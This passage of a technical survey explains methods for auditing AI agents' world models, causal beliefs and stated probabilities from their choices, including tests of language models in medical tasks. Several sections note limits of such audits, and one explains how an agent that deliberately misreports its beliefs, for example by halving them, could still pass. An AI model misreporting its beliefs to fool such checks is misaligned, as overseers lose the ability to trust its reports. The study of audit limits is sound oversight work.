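This is also where the result improves on the better-known good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby count this policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state, but it may assign the same action to every state. A robot that always leans on a door to keep it shut would therefore count as having a model, even though nobody could use its policy to predict what the door would do if the robot stopped leaning.

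*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) connects this weakness to the choice of test. A constant policy can be good enough when only the next step matters, or when one answer is almost always right. If the lift comes 99% of the time and the auditor only asks the robot to bet on whether it will come, a robot that always bets "yes" will look well informed. The auditor needs questions with different right answers, and varying k provides them.

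### Agents that act at random or cannot see everything

Many agents, including most language models in normal use, choose their actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chooses between two alternatives by tossing a coin picks the better one half the time, so its failure rate on these goals never exceeds one half, even though its choices reveal nothing about the door.

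The auditor now looks for the value of k at which the agent becomes more likely to choose "at most k" than "more than k". With n tries, and so a depth of 2n + 1, Cifuentes proves that the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L / n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

This guarantee is weaker. With ten tries at the sticky door, it allows an error of up to 0.32 for an optimal agent and 0.49 for one with δ = 0.4, although a thousand tries reduce the second figure to 0.03. Randomness helps an agent succeed with less knowledge. A deterministic robot with δ = 0.4 had to switch at 2 or 3, but one that randomizes its choices may switch at 2, 3 or 4. The auditor must also repeat each question many times to learn which action is more likely.

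Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals that the agent must be good at. Listing every sequence allowed by "at most 3 openings in ten tries or more than 3" takes 1,024 sequences, and with 100 tries it takes about 10³⁰. Instead, the agent can choose between two sequences, r openings in a row or s failures in a row, which are the goals from the simplified algorithm in the experiment. For deterministic agents, the error falls as log n / n, faster than in the original guarantee. The goals have depth up to 2n + 1 if the agent is optimal, and up to 6n + 1 if δ is merely below one half, because the proof then uses up to 3n tries.

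Even the best agent almost never achieves the longer of these simpler goals. At the sticky door, the probability of 100 failures in a row is about 3 in 10 quadrillion, which is too low for anyone to check by counting successes whether an agent's success rate is within 40% of it. With the original goals, the best agent succeeds at least half the time, so an auditor can measure performance in a reasonable number of runs.

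The other extension in the paper covers agents that see only part of the state. Cifuentes proves that the same guarantee holds even in a world where every state looks identical to the agent, because the goals have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it ten times without ever knowing where it is. It therefore only has to get its first choice right, and for that it must know how often the door opens. The proof also requires goals that refer to the true state of the world, which the agent may be unable to see. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the true probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success.

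Nayebi takes the more natural approach of asking what the agent expects to observe. Even-odds bets aren't enough for this, because an agent that bets on the door opening may think the chance is 60% or 90%. So Nayebi has the agent choose between that bet and a lottery with a known chance of success, and varies that chance. If the agent never makes a mistake, ten evenly spaced lotteries determine its probabilities with a typical error of at most 0.05. An average regret of 1% raises that limit to 0.15. These lotteries supply the scale that immediate goals lack. But like the decision theorists' lottery tickets, they mislead the auditor if the agent cares more about succeeding in some situations than in others.

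Nayebi also proves a result close to what the experiment suggested, that good average performance is enough. One version of the bound limits the average error to 1.73/√n plus 1.5 times the average regret, plus a term that shrinks as 1/n. The regret term doesn't shrink with more tries, so an average regret of 2% may still leave an average error of 0.03 however long the test is.

Lu and colleagues drop the requirement of general competence. Their auditor examines one transition at a time and assumes only that the agent is good at goals involving that transition. The agent chooses between seeing the door open exactly r times and exactly r + 1 times. An optimal robot at the sticky door would first choose the lower number at r = 3, which gives an estimate of 3.5/11, or 0.32. The error is guaranteed to be at most 0.045, compared with 0.145 under the original theorem. But the guarantee weakens quickly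 as the agent gets worse, and at δ = 0.4 it is useless. The algorithm also takes the true probability as an input, so it certifies that an agent agrees with a fact the auditor already knows.

| Result | Agent | Depth of goals with n tries | How the error limit behaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Deterministic, δ below 1 | 2n + 1 | Falls as 1/√n |
| Cifuentes, random policies | May act at random, δ below ½ | 2n + 1 | Falls as 1/√n, more slowly if δ is near ½ |
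| Cifuentes, two sequences | Deterministic, δ below ½ | 2n + 1 | Falls as log n / n |
| Nayebi | May act at random, low regret on average | Uses n for both | Falls as 1/√n to a floor set by the regret |
| Lu and colleagues | Deterministic, δ below ½ for one transition | Uses n for both | Falls as 1/n to a floor set by δ |

### The agent's model or the real world?

These guarantees all concern the true transition probabilities, because they measure competence by real success. An agent with a low failure rate must make choices that fit those probabilities. The guarantees can therefore show that an agent knows something, but they can't by themselves show that it believes something false.

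The delivery robot from the last section behaves as if the lift comes 46% of the time, when it really comes 90% of the time. Suppose the auditor asks it to choose between two goals for ten calls, "at most k arrivals" and "more than k arrivals". As k rises, a well-informed robot would switch to "at most k" at k = 9, but this one switches at k = 5. An auditor who doesn't know how often the lift comes and assumes that the robot is competent would naturally, but wrongly, conclude that it comes about half the time.

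If the auditor does know the lift, they can see that the robot isn't competent at these goals. When k is 5, it chooses "at most 5", which happens less than 0.2% of the time, although the alternative would succeed 99.8% of the time. Its failure rate is so close to 1 that the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The robot may switch at 5 because it has a false belief about the lift, because it gets the arithmetic wrong, or because it isn't trying to achieve the goal.

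Richens and colleagues offer a variant for this case, which assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own world model. The same algorithm then recovers that model, with the same limits on the error. If the delivery robot is optimal according to its own model, a switch at 5 means that it thinks the lift comes between about 45% and 55% of the time. Richens and colleagues point out that this variant requires much less of the agent than Savage's theory of rational choice does. The agent can plan imperfectly, and the auditor needs to see only which option it chooses, not how it ranks them all.

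An auditor can't observe whether the assumption holds, though. The auditor can measure the agent's real competence by letting it act and counting its successes. But the agent's competence judged by its own beliefs depends on how often its plans would succeed if those beliefs were true, and the auditor can't calculate that without already knowing the beliefs.

An auditor can check the recovered model indirectly. The algorithm estimates the chance of each outcome separately, so the auditor can test whether the chances of everything that can follow an action add up to about one. The model should also predict the agent's choices between goals that the auditor didn't use to build it. A robot that answers by habit, or at random, would probably fail these checks. But the robot from the last section whose planner inflates the chance of failure would pass them, and so would a robot that consistently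 pretends to hold the false belief.

The main theorem assumes that the agent is competent. An auditor who establishes this by watching the robot try the door ten times could also estimate the probability that the door opens by counting. The extraction algorithm is therefore useful only if the auditor has another reason to trust the agent's competence at these goals. Richens and colleagues hope the algorithm will help people supervise agents that understand their environment better than the supervisors do. The auditor would then have to assume that competence on goals people can check extends to goals they can't.

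The theorem establishes only that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct how the environment behaves. Richens and colleagues say that it doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan, and that it doesn't settle what the agent knows in any deeper sense. It also doesn't capture every kind of knowledge about causes, since an agent may need to know more to cope with changes to its environment than to pursue new goals in the same one.

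The task would be far easier with access to the Q-values that some agents compute for their actions. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) recovers world models from these values. The equation in the last section that links Q-values to transition probabilities holds for each goal separately, so in a world with 20 states, 20 suitable goals give enough equations to solve for the probabilities. The black-box method needs thousands of questions because an agent's choices show only which Q-value is largest.

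Letcher and colleagues describe a model that fits an agent's Q-values as one possible subjective belief of the agent. Their method doesn't require the Q-values to be accurate. In one test, they trained an agent to move a simulated arm to four positions and extracted its model. They then trained a new policy entirely inside that model, and it did nearly as well as possible at reaching set speeds, which the original agent had never practised. An auditor who tested the original agent only on the goals it had practised wouldn't have known that it had learned enough for this.

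### Language-model agents

No published work appears to have run the extraction algorithm on a language-model agent. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, 2026) comes closest. It proves a version of the theorem for agents that are competent only with the actions that work reliably in a given situation, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it. This version also allows the agent to fall short on some goals, as long as this is unlikely for any one goal. An auditor could use such an agent's choices to recover a partial model that covers the reliable actions.

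Their experiments don't test this. They give a language model a description of some blocks on a table and a proposed action, and ask it to predict what happens next. A search program then uses the predictions to plan for a simulated robot arm. With three blocks, the program finished the task in 5 steps on average when it considered only actions the language model had listed as possible, but never finished within the 10-step limit when it considered every action. This shows that the model's predictions are useful for planning, but not what a language model's own choices imply about its beliefs. *From Word to World* (2025) likewise trains and tests language models on predicting the next state of text-based environments, and finds that they can keep track of a situation over many steps if their training covers enough different behaviour.

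According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), the knowledge these agents rely on is usually spread across their prompts, model weights, stored documents, tools and controlling software, which makes it hard to inspect. The extraction algorithm would avoid this problem because it treats all of these parts as a single policy and needs only the resulting choices.

The assumptions about the environment are harder to satisfy. An agent that deletes a database may be unable to recover it, so it can't try the deletion ten times. The auditor could restore a copy of the system after every try. A company's real network also has far too many states to list, and its other users keep changing it.

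Relying on the first action can also mislead the auditor. A language model that reads "at most 3 of 10 tries, or more than 3" may treat it as an exam question about probability. It would then be reporting what it thinks, much as it would if asked directly, and its answer might not match how it behaves when something depends on the result. To avoid this, the auditor would sometimes have to make the agent carry out the option it chose.

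Testing a few important transitions would be more realistic. Lu and colleagues suggest this for steps such as logging in or submitting a checkout form, on which a whole task can depend. With 100 tries, a binary search takes 7 questions. Because the model's answers vary, the auditor might ask each question 20 times, which would take 140 choices per transition.

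## Predicting behaviour in changed environments

A model of an agent's beliefs can fit everything the agent has done so far and still predict its behaviour wrongly once its surroundings change. Suppose the delivery robot takes the ramp whenever the lobby lights are on and the lift whenever they are off. It may believe that the lights slow the lift down, perhaps because they share a circuit. Or it may believe that the people who crowd the lift in working hours also switch on the lights. Both beliefs explain every trip. If the manager starts leaving the lights on all night, a robot with the first belief will take the ramp at 3 a.m., and a robot with the second will take the lift.

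Lu and colleagues prove a similar result about agents that fall short on some goals. One can construct a model that misdescribes the real environment but under which the agent's behaviour looks competent. This matters to auditors because they usually test an agent in one environment and its owner then uses it in another, and because some situations are too dangerous to test.

### Causal models and interventions

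The two robots have different beliefs about what causes what. A structural causal model represents such beliefs by giving each variable a rule that sets its value from other variables and hidden factors outside the model. An intervention, written do(Z = 1), replaces the rule for Z with the fixed value 1 and leaves the other rules unchanged. Seeing the lobby lights on is evidence that it is working hours, but switching them on doesn't make it working hours.

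Bellot and colleagues ask how well an auditor who has only watched an agent can predict its choices after an intervention. The model from which they derive the agent's beliefs is a causal one, and they assume that the agent picks whatever has the highest expected utility according to it. In symbols, the agent is grounded if

P̂_d(v) = P_d(v) for every decision d

where P̂_d(v) is the probability that the agent's model gives to the outcome v after decision d, and P_d(v) is the true probability in the environment where the auditor watched the agent. The outcome v covers all the variables in the model.

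After a change in the environment, the agent is weakly predictable if the auditor can rule out at least one decision. The auditor can rule out a decision if some alternative is better under every model that fits the data and the assumptions, even if the better alternative differs between models. The agent is strongly predictable if the auditor can rule out all decisions but one. When there are only two decisions, the two conditions are equivalent.

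### Two models of the same patients

The paper's main example is an AI agent that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease. Blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, also affects the disease. Patients come in five hidden types, each a fifth of the population. The agent tries to get as many patients as possible to recover. It is grounded, so it is right about how often patients recover on each treatment. The hospital wants to use the agent for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows which treatments work for each type according to two models the agent might have, first in ordinary conditions and then with the second drug.

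| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Works in ordinary conditions | Works at pressure 1, model A | Works at pressure 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| Recovery rate, treatment 0 | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
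| Recovery rate, treatment 1 | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The auditor sees each patient's blood pressure, treatment and outcome, but not their type. In ordinary conditions the two models imply the same data, and an agent with either model would prescribe treatment 1. With the second drug, an agent with model A would still prescribe treatment 1, but one with model B would switch to treatment 0. The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5. These patients normally have a blood pressure of 0, so the records contain no evidence of how they would respond at 1.

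By the same reasoning, the auditor can use the records to put bounds on the agent's expected recovery rates. Types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients, already have a blood pressure of 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them. All of them recover on treatment 1 and half recover on treatment 0, so they contribute 0.4 to the recovery rate for treatment 1 and 0.2 to the rate for treatment 0. The other 60% might all recover or all fail to recover on either treatment. The agent's expected recovery rate is therefore between 0.4 and 1 for treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0.

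Bellot and colleagues call the difference between two decisions' expected utilities the preference gap. The gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and model B reaches this limit. The gap for treatment 0 over treatment 1 is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The auditor could rule out a treatment only if the lower limit of the other treatment's gap over it were above zero. Neither limit is, so the agent isn't even weakly predictable. The records help a little, since without them both limits would be −1.

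The auditor also needs records of both treatments. An agent that had always prescribed treatment 1 would have left no evidence about treatment 0. The paper therefore assumes that the agent tried every decision at least sometimes, for instance while it was still learning.

### What grounding assumes

Grounding rules out false beliefs about what the agent's decisions do in the original environment. If the agent thought that treatment 1 cured only 50% of ordinary patients, when it cures 60%, it would not be grounded and these limits wouldn't apply to it. The auditor can't confirm grounding from the agent's ordinary prescriptions, because choosing treatment 1 shows only that the agent expects it to do better than treatment 0. The agent would make the same choice if it thought the recovery rates were 10% for treatment 1 and 5% for treatment 0.

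A grounded agent can still be badly wrong about a new environment. Suppose model A is true but the agent has model B. With the second drug, it will prescribe treatment 0 and expect 80% of patients to recover, but only 20% will. Nothing in its record would have revealed this mistake, because the two models agree about everything that has happened so far.

### When an auditor can rule out a decision

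The first theorem in the paper generalises this calculation to an agent that sees some facts about the situation, c, before it decides. Suppose the change fixes a variable Z at the value z. For each decision d, let p_d be the chance that the facts are c and Z already has the value z, and let m_d be the average utility in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let q_d be the chance that Z has some other value. The agent is weakly predictable if and only if, for some pair of decisions d and d*,

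m_d p_d / (p_d + q_d) > (m_d* p_d* + q_d*) / (p_d* + q_d*)

The left side is the lowest value that any grounded model gives decision d, and the right side is the highest value that any grounded model gives d*. If the left side is greater, the agent won't choose d*. In the medical example, the agent sees nothing before it decides, so p and q add up to one. Treatment 1 is worth at least 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 and treatment 0 at most 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.8, as before.

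The agent is easier to predict when the new conditions were already common in the old environment. If the recovery rates among patients with a blood pressure of 1 stayed at 100% and 50%, the auditor could rule out treatment 0 once more than two-thirds of ordinary patients had a blood pressure of 1. The condition is both necessary and sufficient, so no analysis of the same data could do better without further assumptions. When the inequality fails for every pair of decisions, different decisions are best under different grounded models.

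Data from a second environment can narrow the range. Suppose the new hospital will fix patients' blood pressure at 1 and put everyone on a low-salt diet. Half of the original patients already follow this diet, whatever their blood pressure, so only 20% have both the right blood pressure and the right diet. The response of the other 80% is unknown. If the auditor also has records from a ward where everyone was on the diet, and the diet doesn't affect blood pressure, 40% of the patients in that ward match the new conditions and the unknown share falls to 60%. Bellot and colleagues prove that an auditor can calculate the worst case for one decision from one environment and the best case for the other decision from a different environment, and use whichever pair of environments gives the tightest limit. This requires more data and the stronger assumption that the agent is grounded in each environment.

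The auditor also has to know what the change is. Suppose the agent learns only that something about patients' blood pressure will be different. For all the auditor knows, the agent may expect everyone's blood pressure to be the reverse of what it was. Nobody has observed these patients with their blood pressure reversed, so the agent could believe that either treatment cures everyone and the other cures nobody. The paper proves that the limits are then always −1, however much data the auditor has.

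Partial information about the change helps somewhat. In another version of the example, the hospital wants to use the agent for older patients, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1. Both the auditor and the agent know this figure but not the reason for it. For patients with a blood pressure of 1, the lower limit on the advantage of treatment 1 is then about −0.56, but the lower limit for treatment 0 is still −1. The formula doesn't always give the tightest possible limits, so an agent may be predictable even when the formula doesn't show it.

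### Weaker assumptions and wider limits

An agent's beliefs are unlikely to match the real frequencies exactly. Bellot and colleagues therefore consider approximate grounding, in which the agent's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to a set amount. When they allowed a difference of 0.1 in total variation, so that no event's probability could be off by more than 0.1, the limits widened from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. They found these figures by sampling possible beliefs at random, which can miss the most extreme ones. Moving 0.1 of probability in the least favourable direction for each treatment gives −0.6 and −0.9. In either case, the auditor has to decide in advance how wrong the agent might be and can't work this out from the data.

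The agent may also have learned to pursue a proxy for the goal its developers measure. Suppose it has its own criterion for health, and the auditor knows only that it counts at least 90% of patients who recover by the official measure as healthy. With the second drug, treatment 1 is then worth at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the agent. Treatment 0 could be worth as much as 1, because the agent may count any number of the patients who don't recover by the official measure as healthy. The limit for treatment 1 is therefore 0.36 − 1 = −0.64, and the limit for treatment 0 is −0.82.

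| What the auditor assumes | Smallest advantage of treatment 1 | Smallest advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded agent, known goal, pressure fixed at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but beliefs may be off by 0.1 (sampled) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but with a proxy goal that matches at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Grounded agent, known goal, 90% of patients will have pressure 1 | −0.56 | −1 |
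| Grounded agent, known goal, unspecified change in blood pressure | −1 | −1 |

Knowledge about causes, by contrast, can tighten the limits on what the auditor predicts. Suppose the auditor could assume that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, and that the agent believes this too. Recovery among patients who already have a blood pressure of 1 would then indicate how all patients would respond at 1. The expected recovery rates would be 100% on treatment 1 and 50% on treatment 0, so the auditor could predict with certainty that the agent would choose treatment 1. A weaker assumption, that no hidden factor affects both among patients who are alike in some recorded respect, still gives tighter limits than grounding alone.

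All these results assume unlimited data, so an auditor with few records should also allow for sampling error. They also exclude feedback loops, where two variables affect each other. They may fail for an agent that doesn't simply maximise expected utility, such as one trained never to take certain harmful actions, whatever the benefit.

### Does the agent think it is being fair, or doing harm?

An auditor may want to know whether an agent thinks its decisions are unfair. Bellot and colleagues adapt a definition of fairness that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. The agent considers a decision fair if it believes that the people in one group (such as women) who receive it would have had the same expected utility if they had belonged to the other group. The fairness gap is the difference between the two expected utilities.

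The agent's behaviour places no useful limit on this belief. If 70% of the women recover, the agent may believe that anywhere from none to all of them would have recovered if they had been men, so the gap is between −0.7 and 0.3. In general, with an average utility of m, the gap is between −m and 1 − m. Because this range always includes zero, the auditor can never show that the agent considers a decision unfair. Nor can the auditor ever show that the agent considers it nearly fair, since the range is always one unit wide.

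An auditor can still compare recovery rates between groups, or submit the same patient record twice with only the sex changed. These tests show whether the agent's decisions or their results differ between groups, which may be all that a regulator needs. They don't show what the agent believes would have happened to the same person if their sex had been different.

Fairness in this sense is hard to audit because it is counterfactual, and so depends on what would have happened to the same person under different conditions. Nayebi proves a related limit on the methods that recover transition probabilities from an agent's choices between goals. An auditor who knows the exact probability of every outcome after every action still can't, in general, determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion. In the medical example, 40% of ordinary patients recover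 on treatment 0 and 60% on treatment 1, but these figures don't show whether the patients who recover on treatment 0 would also have recovered on treatment 1.

Beliefs about harm are counterfactual too, but behaviour does limit them. On the definition in the paper, a treatment harms a patient who would have recovered on the default treatment but doesn't recover on this one. If the recovery rate is r₀ on the default and r₁ on the chosen treatment, the share of patients that a grounded agent believes it harms is

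at least max(0, r₀ − r₁) and at most min(r₀, 1 − r₁)

The lower limit holds because, if fewer patients recover on the chosen treatment, some must have lost out. The upper limit holds because a harmed patient must both recover on the default and fail to recover on the other treatment. (The inequality printed in the paper uses r₀ + r₁ − 1 in place of r₀ − r₁, and r₁ in place of 1 − r₁. This appears to be a slip, because it would imply that everyone is harmed when both treatments always work.)

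For the medical agent, with treatment 0 as the default, the limits on the harm from treatment 1 are 0 and 40%. The harm is 20% in both of the table's models, since treatment 1 harms only type 3. The limits are more informative when the default works well. If the default cures 90% of patients and the agent chooses a treatment that cures 60%, the agent must believe that it is harming between 30% and 40% of patients. An auditor could conclude this without questioning the agent, but only by assuming that the agent knows both recovery rates.

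### Agents that adapt to many changes

These limits are wide because the auditor has watched the agent in only one or a few environments. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead study an agent that performs well after a very large range of changes to its environment. They prove that its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of that environment. As with the method in the last section, the auditor finds the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another, but here the environment changes while the agent's goal stays the same.

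Suppose an agent predicts whether a hospital patient will get worse overnight, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The auditor wants to know how likely the agent thinks the patient is to get worse when a drug fixes their blood pressure at 1. When the drug is given alone, the agent predicts that the patient will get worse, so it must think the chance is at least 50%. To measure the chance, the auditor gives the patient the drug with probability q, and otherwise a treatment that guarantees a stable night. The agent knows q but not which of the two the patient received.

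If the agent thinks the drug leads to an 80% chance of getting worse, the overall chance is 0.8q. The agent should predict "worse" when this is above 0.5, or when q is above 0.625. An auditor who observes a switch at 0.625 can divide 0.5 by 0.625 to recover the agent's 80% estimate.

The auditor then repeats the test with blood pressure fixed at 0. Suppose this gives a 0.3 chance of getting worse. Since changing blood pressure changes this chance, the agent's choices imply that blood pressure is a cause of getting worse. The auditor can also work out how common high blood pressure is. If a similar test without the drug gives an overall chance of 0.4, then 20% of patients must have a blood pressure of 1, because 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4. The proof works backwards from the variables that affect utility directly to their causes, then to the causes of those causes. An Alignment Forum post,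 *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the same intuition that an agent has to take into account everything upstream of an outcome to control it under many disturbances.

The auditor can therefore learn about variables the agent never sees by studying a single decision whose utility the auditor knows. But the theorem requires the agent to do well after every change that fixes or transforms any of the variables, and after every random mixture of such changes. The best decision must also depend on the environment, since otherwise the agent could ignore the environment. The auditor learns nothing about variables that don't affect utility, and the method fails in some finely balanced environments. For example, a variable that affects how much the outcome varies, but not its average, may never change the best decision.

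Richens and Everitt allow the agent to know what has changed because they want to find out what knowledge it needs even in this easier case. They compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To make good decisions immediately, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

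The causal model can also be recovered from an imperfect agent, and if the agent's regret is small, the error in the model grows in proportion to it. In the hospital example, an agent that may lose up to 0.1 of expected utility could switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, which gives estimates between 0.73 and 0.89. An auditor would miss a weak causal link, such as one that changes the chance from 0.80 to 0.75. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a nearly correct causal model has enough information to make nearly optimal decisions after any of these changes.

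Their proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. This includes predicting a patient's outcome but excludes treating the patient and most of what robots and software agents do. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents that change their environment, such as a factory robot that handles tools and transforms products. They also give an algorithm that extracts the agent's causal knowledge and can use anything the auditor already knows about causes.

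Today's language models may not be robust enough for these theorems to apply. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests how well they predict events in simulated worlds with many agents, and finds that a model that forecasts well may not understand the effects of interventions. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities, but another model was better at predicting the direction of an intervention's effect. Most models predicted the direction better than chance, but nearly all estimated the size of the effects so poorly that predicting no effect would have been more accurate. An auditor who treated good forecasts as evidence of causal knowledge would have overrated these models.

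Like the main theorem in the last section, Richens and Everitt's theorem recovers the true model because it measures competence by real success. The hospital calculation also works for a false belief if the auditor instead assumes that the agent chooses well given its own beliefs and believes what the auditor tells it about q and the two treatments. The auditor could then compare 0.8 with the real rate.

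### Causal beliefs from preferences

In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) follow the tradition of Savage and ask when an agent's preferences over interventions determine what it believes about causes. They don't assume that the agent is right about anything. The agent can rank simple interventions, such as "set the interest rate to 5%", and conditional ones, such as "if inflation is high, set the interest rate to 5%, and otherwise do nothing".

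Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the agent believes that an interest rate of 5% would lead to 6% unemployment. The auditor offers the agent a choice between setting only the interest rate to 5% and setting both the interest rate to 5% and unemployment to 6%. If the agent thinks unemployment would be 6% anyway, the agent should be indifferent. The auditor can work out the agent's whole set of causal rules by offering many such choices in different circumstances.

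Halpern and Piermont prove that such a model exists if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy five axioms. One, called cancellation, implies among other things that the agent is indifferent between two plans that lead to the same intervention in all circumstances. The others require that:

- the agent is uncertain only about outside circumstances, and not about the causal rules themselves;
- every intervention gives each other variable some value that passes the indifference test;
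- setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else;
- causes never run in a circle.

The causal model is unique if and only if exactly one value passes the indifference test each time. If an agent doesn't care whether unemployment is 5% or 6%, both values pass, so the auditor can't tell which it expects.

Even when the causal model is unique, the agent's probabilities for outside circumstances may not be. In this theory, utility can depend on those circumstances, so an agent may think a recession is more likely, care less about what happens in one, and still make the same choices, like the agent that discounted points earned in tests. An auditor may therefore be able to learn an agent's beliefs about cause and effect without learning how likely it thinks a recession is.

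The theory so far covers only single-step decisions. It is also hard to apply, because nobody can simply set unemployment to 6%, so the auditor can't actually offer the agent that choice. The auditor would have to ask the agent what it would prefer, as with Karni and Schmeidler's imaginary lotteries.

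## Comparing what language models say with what they choose

An auditor can ask a language model directly how likely it thinks something is. The number the model gives, its elicited belief, is useful only if it is related to how the model acts. A model might have learned to produce plausible percentages when asked, but make its decisions on some other basis.

A single decision can't show whether a model acts on the probabilities it states. Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of heart disease at 30% and then diagnoses heart disease. It may not be acting on its own figure, or it may treat a missed case as much worse than a false alarm. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) address this by comparing reports and decisions over many cases. They prove that if a model acts on its stated probabilities, the data must meet two conditions, whatever the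 model values.

### The sufficiency test

Suppose the model states a 30% chance of heart disease for 100 patients. In separate conversations it diagnoses 40 of them and clears the other 60. This isn't a contradiction, because the model may choose partly at random. But if "30%" sums up everything the model knows about whether these patients are ill, the disease should be equally common in both groups. Now suppose that 18 of the 40 diagnosed patients turn out to have it (45%), against 12 of the 60 cleared patients (20%). The decisions then contain information that the stated probability left out. In symbols, the condition is

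P(outcome | stated probability, action) = P(outcome | stated probability)

The proof covers a broad class of imperfect agents. Such an agent picks a probability q(a) for each action to maximise its average expected utility minus a penalty C(q), which depends only on those probabilities. One choice of C gives the softmax rule, and another gives an agent that is penalised for departing from a default policy, as in many training methods for language models. The details of a patient's record affect the agent's choice only through its belief about that patient. If it has the same belief about two patients, it picks the same probabilities for both, so its action gives no further information about which of them is ill. This holds for any utility function and any penalty of this form, so the auditor doesn't need to know either.

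Utility can depend only on the action and whether the patient is ill, not on other details in the record. Otherwise any behaviour would fit, since the utility function could assign a higher value to diagnosing exactly the patients the model diagnosed.

A model can pass even if its stated probability is inaccurate. If half the patients in both groups had the disease, the model would be underestimating the risk but would still pass. Failing doesn't show that the model is hiding something, because it may just be rounding. A model that rounds to the nearest 10% will report 30% both for a patient whose risk it estimates at 26% and for one it estimates at 34%. If it diagnoses only patients above 30%, it will diagnose the second but not the first, even though it reported the same probability for both.

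### The monotonicity test

A model that stated random probabilities and acted at random would pass the sufficiency test, because its actions would carry no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require choices to shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

With two options this is simple, since the share of patients diagnosed should never fall as the risk rises. It gets harder if the model can also defer, because a sensible model might defer rarely when the risk is low, often when it is middling and rarely again when it is high. The solution is to give each action a number d(a), the action's utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. An action's expected utility at belief p is its utility for a healthy patient plus p × d(a).

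Suppose the agent chooses with probabilities q at belief p and q′ at a higher belief p′. It must do at least as well with q at p as it would with q′, and at least as well with q′ at p′ as it would with q. Adding the two inequalities cancels the penalties and leaves

(p′ − p) × [Σ q′(a) d(a) − Σ q(a) d(a)] ≥ 0

Since p′ is larger than p, the average of d can't fall as the belief rises. An auditor who doesn't know d can search for values that make the choices fit. In this invented example, d is 0 for ruling out the disease, 1 for diagnosing it, and unknown for deferring.

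| Stated probability | Rules out | Defers | Diagnoses | Average of d if deferring has 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.11 |
| Middle | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.48 |
| High | 5% | 25% | 70% | 0.84 |

A value of about 0.55 makes the smaller of the two rises as large as possible, at 0.36. Yamin and colleagues use this maximum as their score. A positive score means the choices are strictly consistent, zero means they are only weakly consistent, and a negative score means no values of d can make them fit.

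### What passing leaves open

Yamin and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about what the model values, these two conditions are all that can be tested with data of this kind. If stated probabilities and choices meet both, a near-rational agent that really held those beliefs could have produced them. The researchers compare passing to a failed attempt to disprove the report, and warn that a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

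A model can misreport its beliefs and still pass the auditor's test. Suppose it always states half the probability it believes, so that it reports 30% when it believes 60%. Halving preserves every distinction between patients, so the stated probabilities carry the same information as the model's beliefs. It also keeps patients in the same order, so the model is still more likely to diagnose when its stated probability is higher. The auditor will see it diagnosing at surprisingly low stated probabilities and conclude that it gives great weight to avoiding missed cases. Even a model that subtracted its believed probability from 100%, reporting 40% when it believed 60%, would pass unless the auditor assumed that diagnosing is worth more when the patient is ill.

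### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The first two tasks used patient records, and a pediatrics expert built probability models for the others. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that neither answer could influence the other. For the decision, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

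All 16 combinations of task and model failed the sufficiency test. To measure how much the stated probabilities left out, the researchers trained a statistical program to predict who had the condition, first from the stated probability alone and then from both the probability and the model's decision.

| Model or task | Average reduction in squared error from adding the decision |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
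| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
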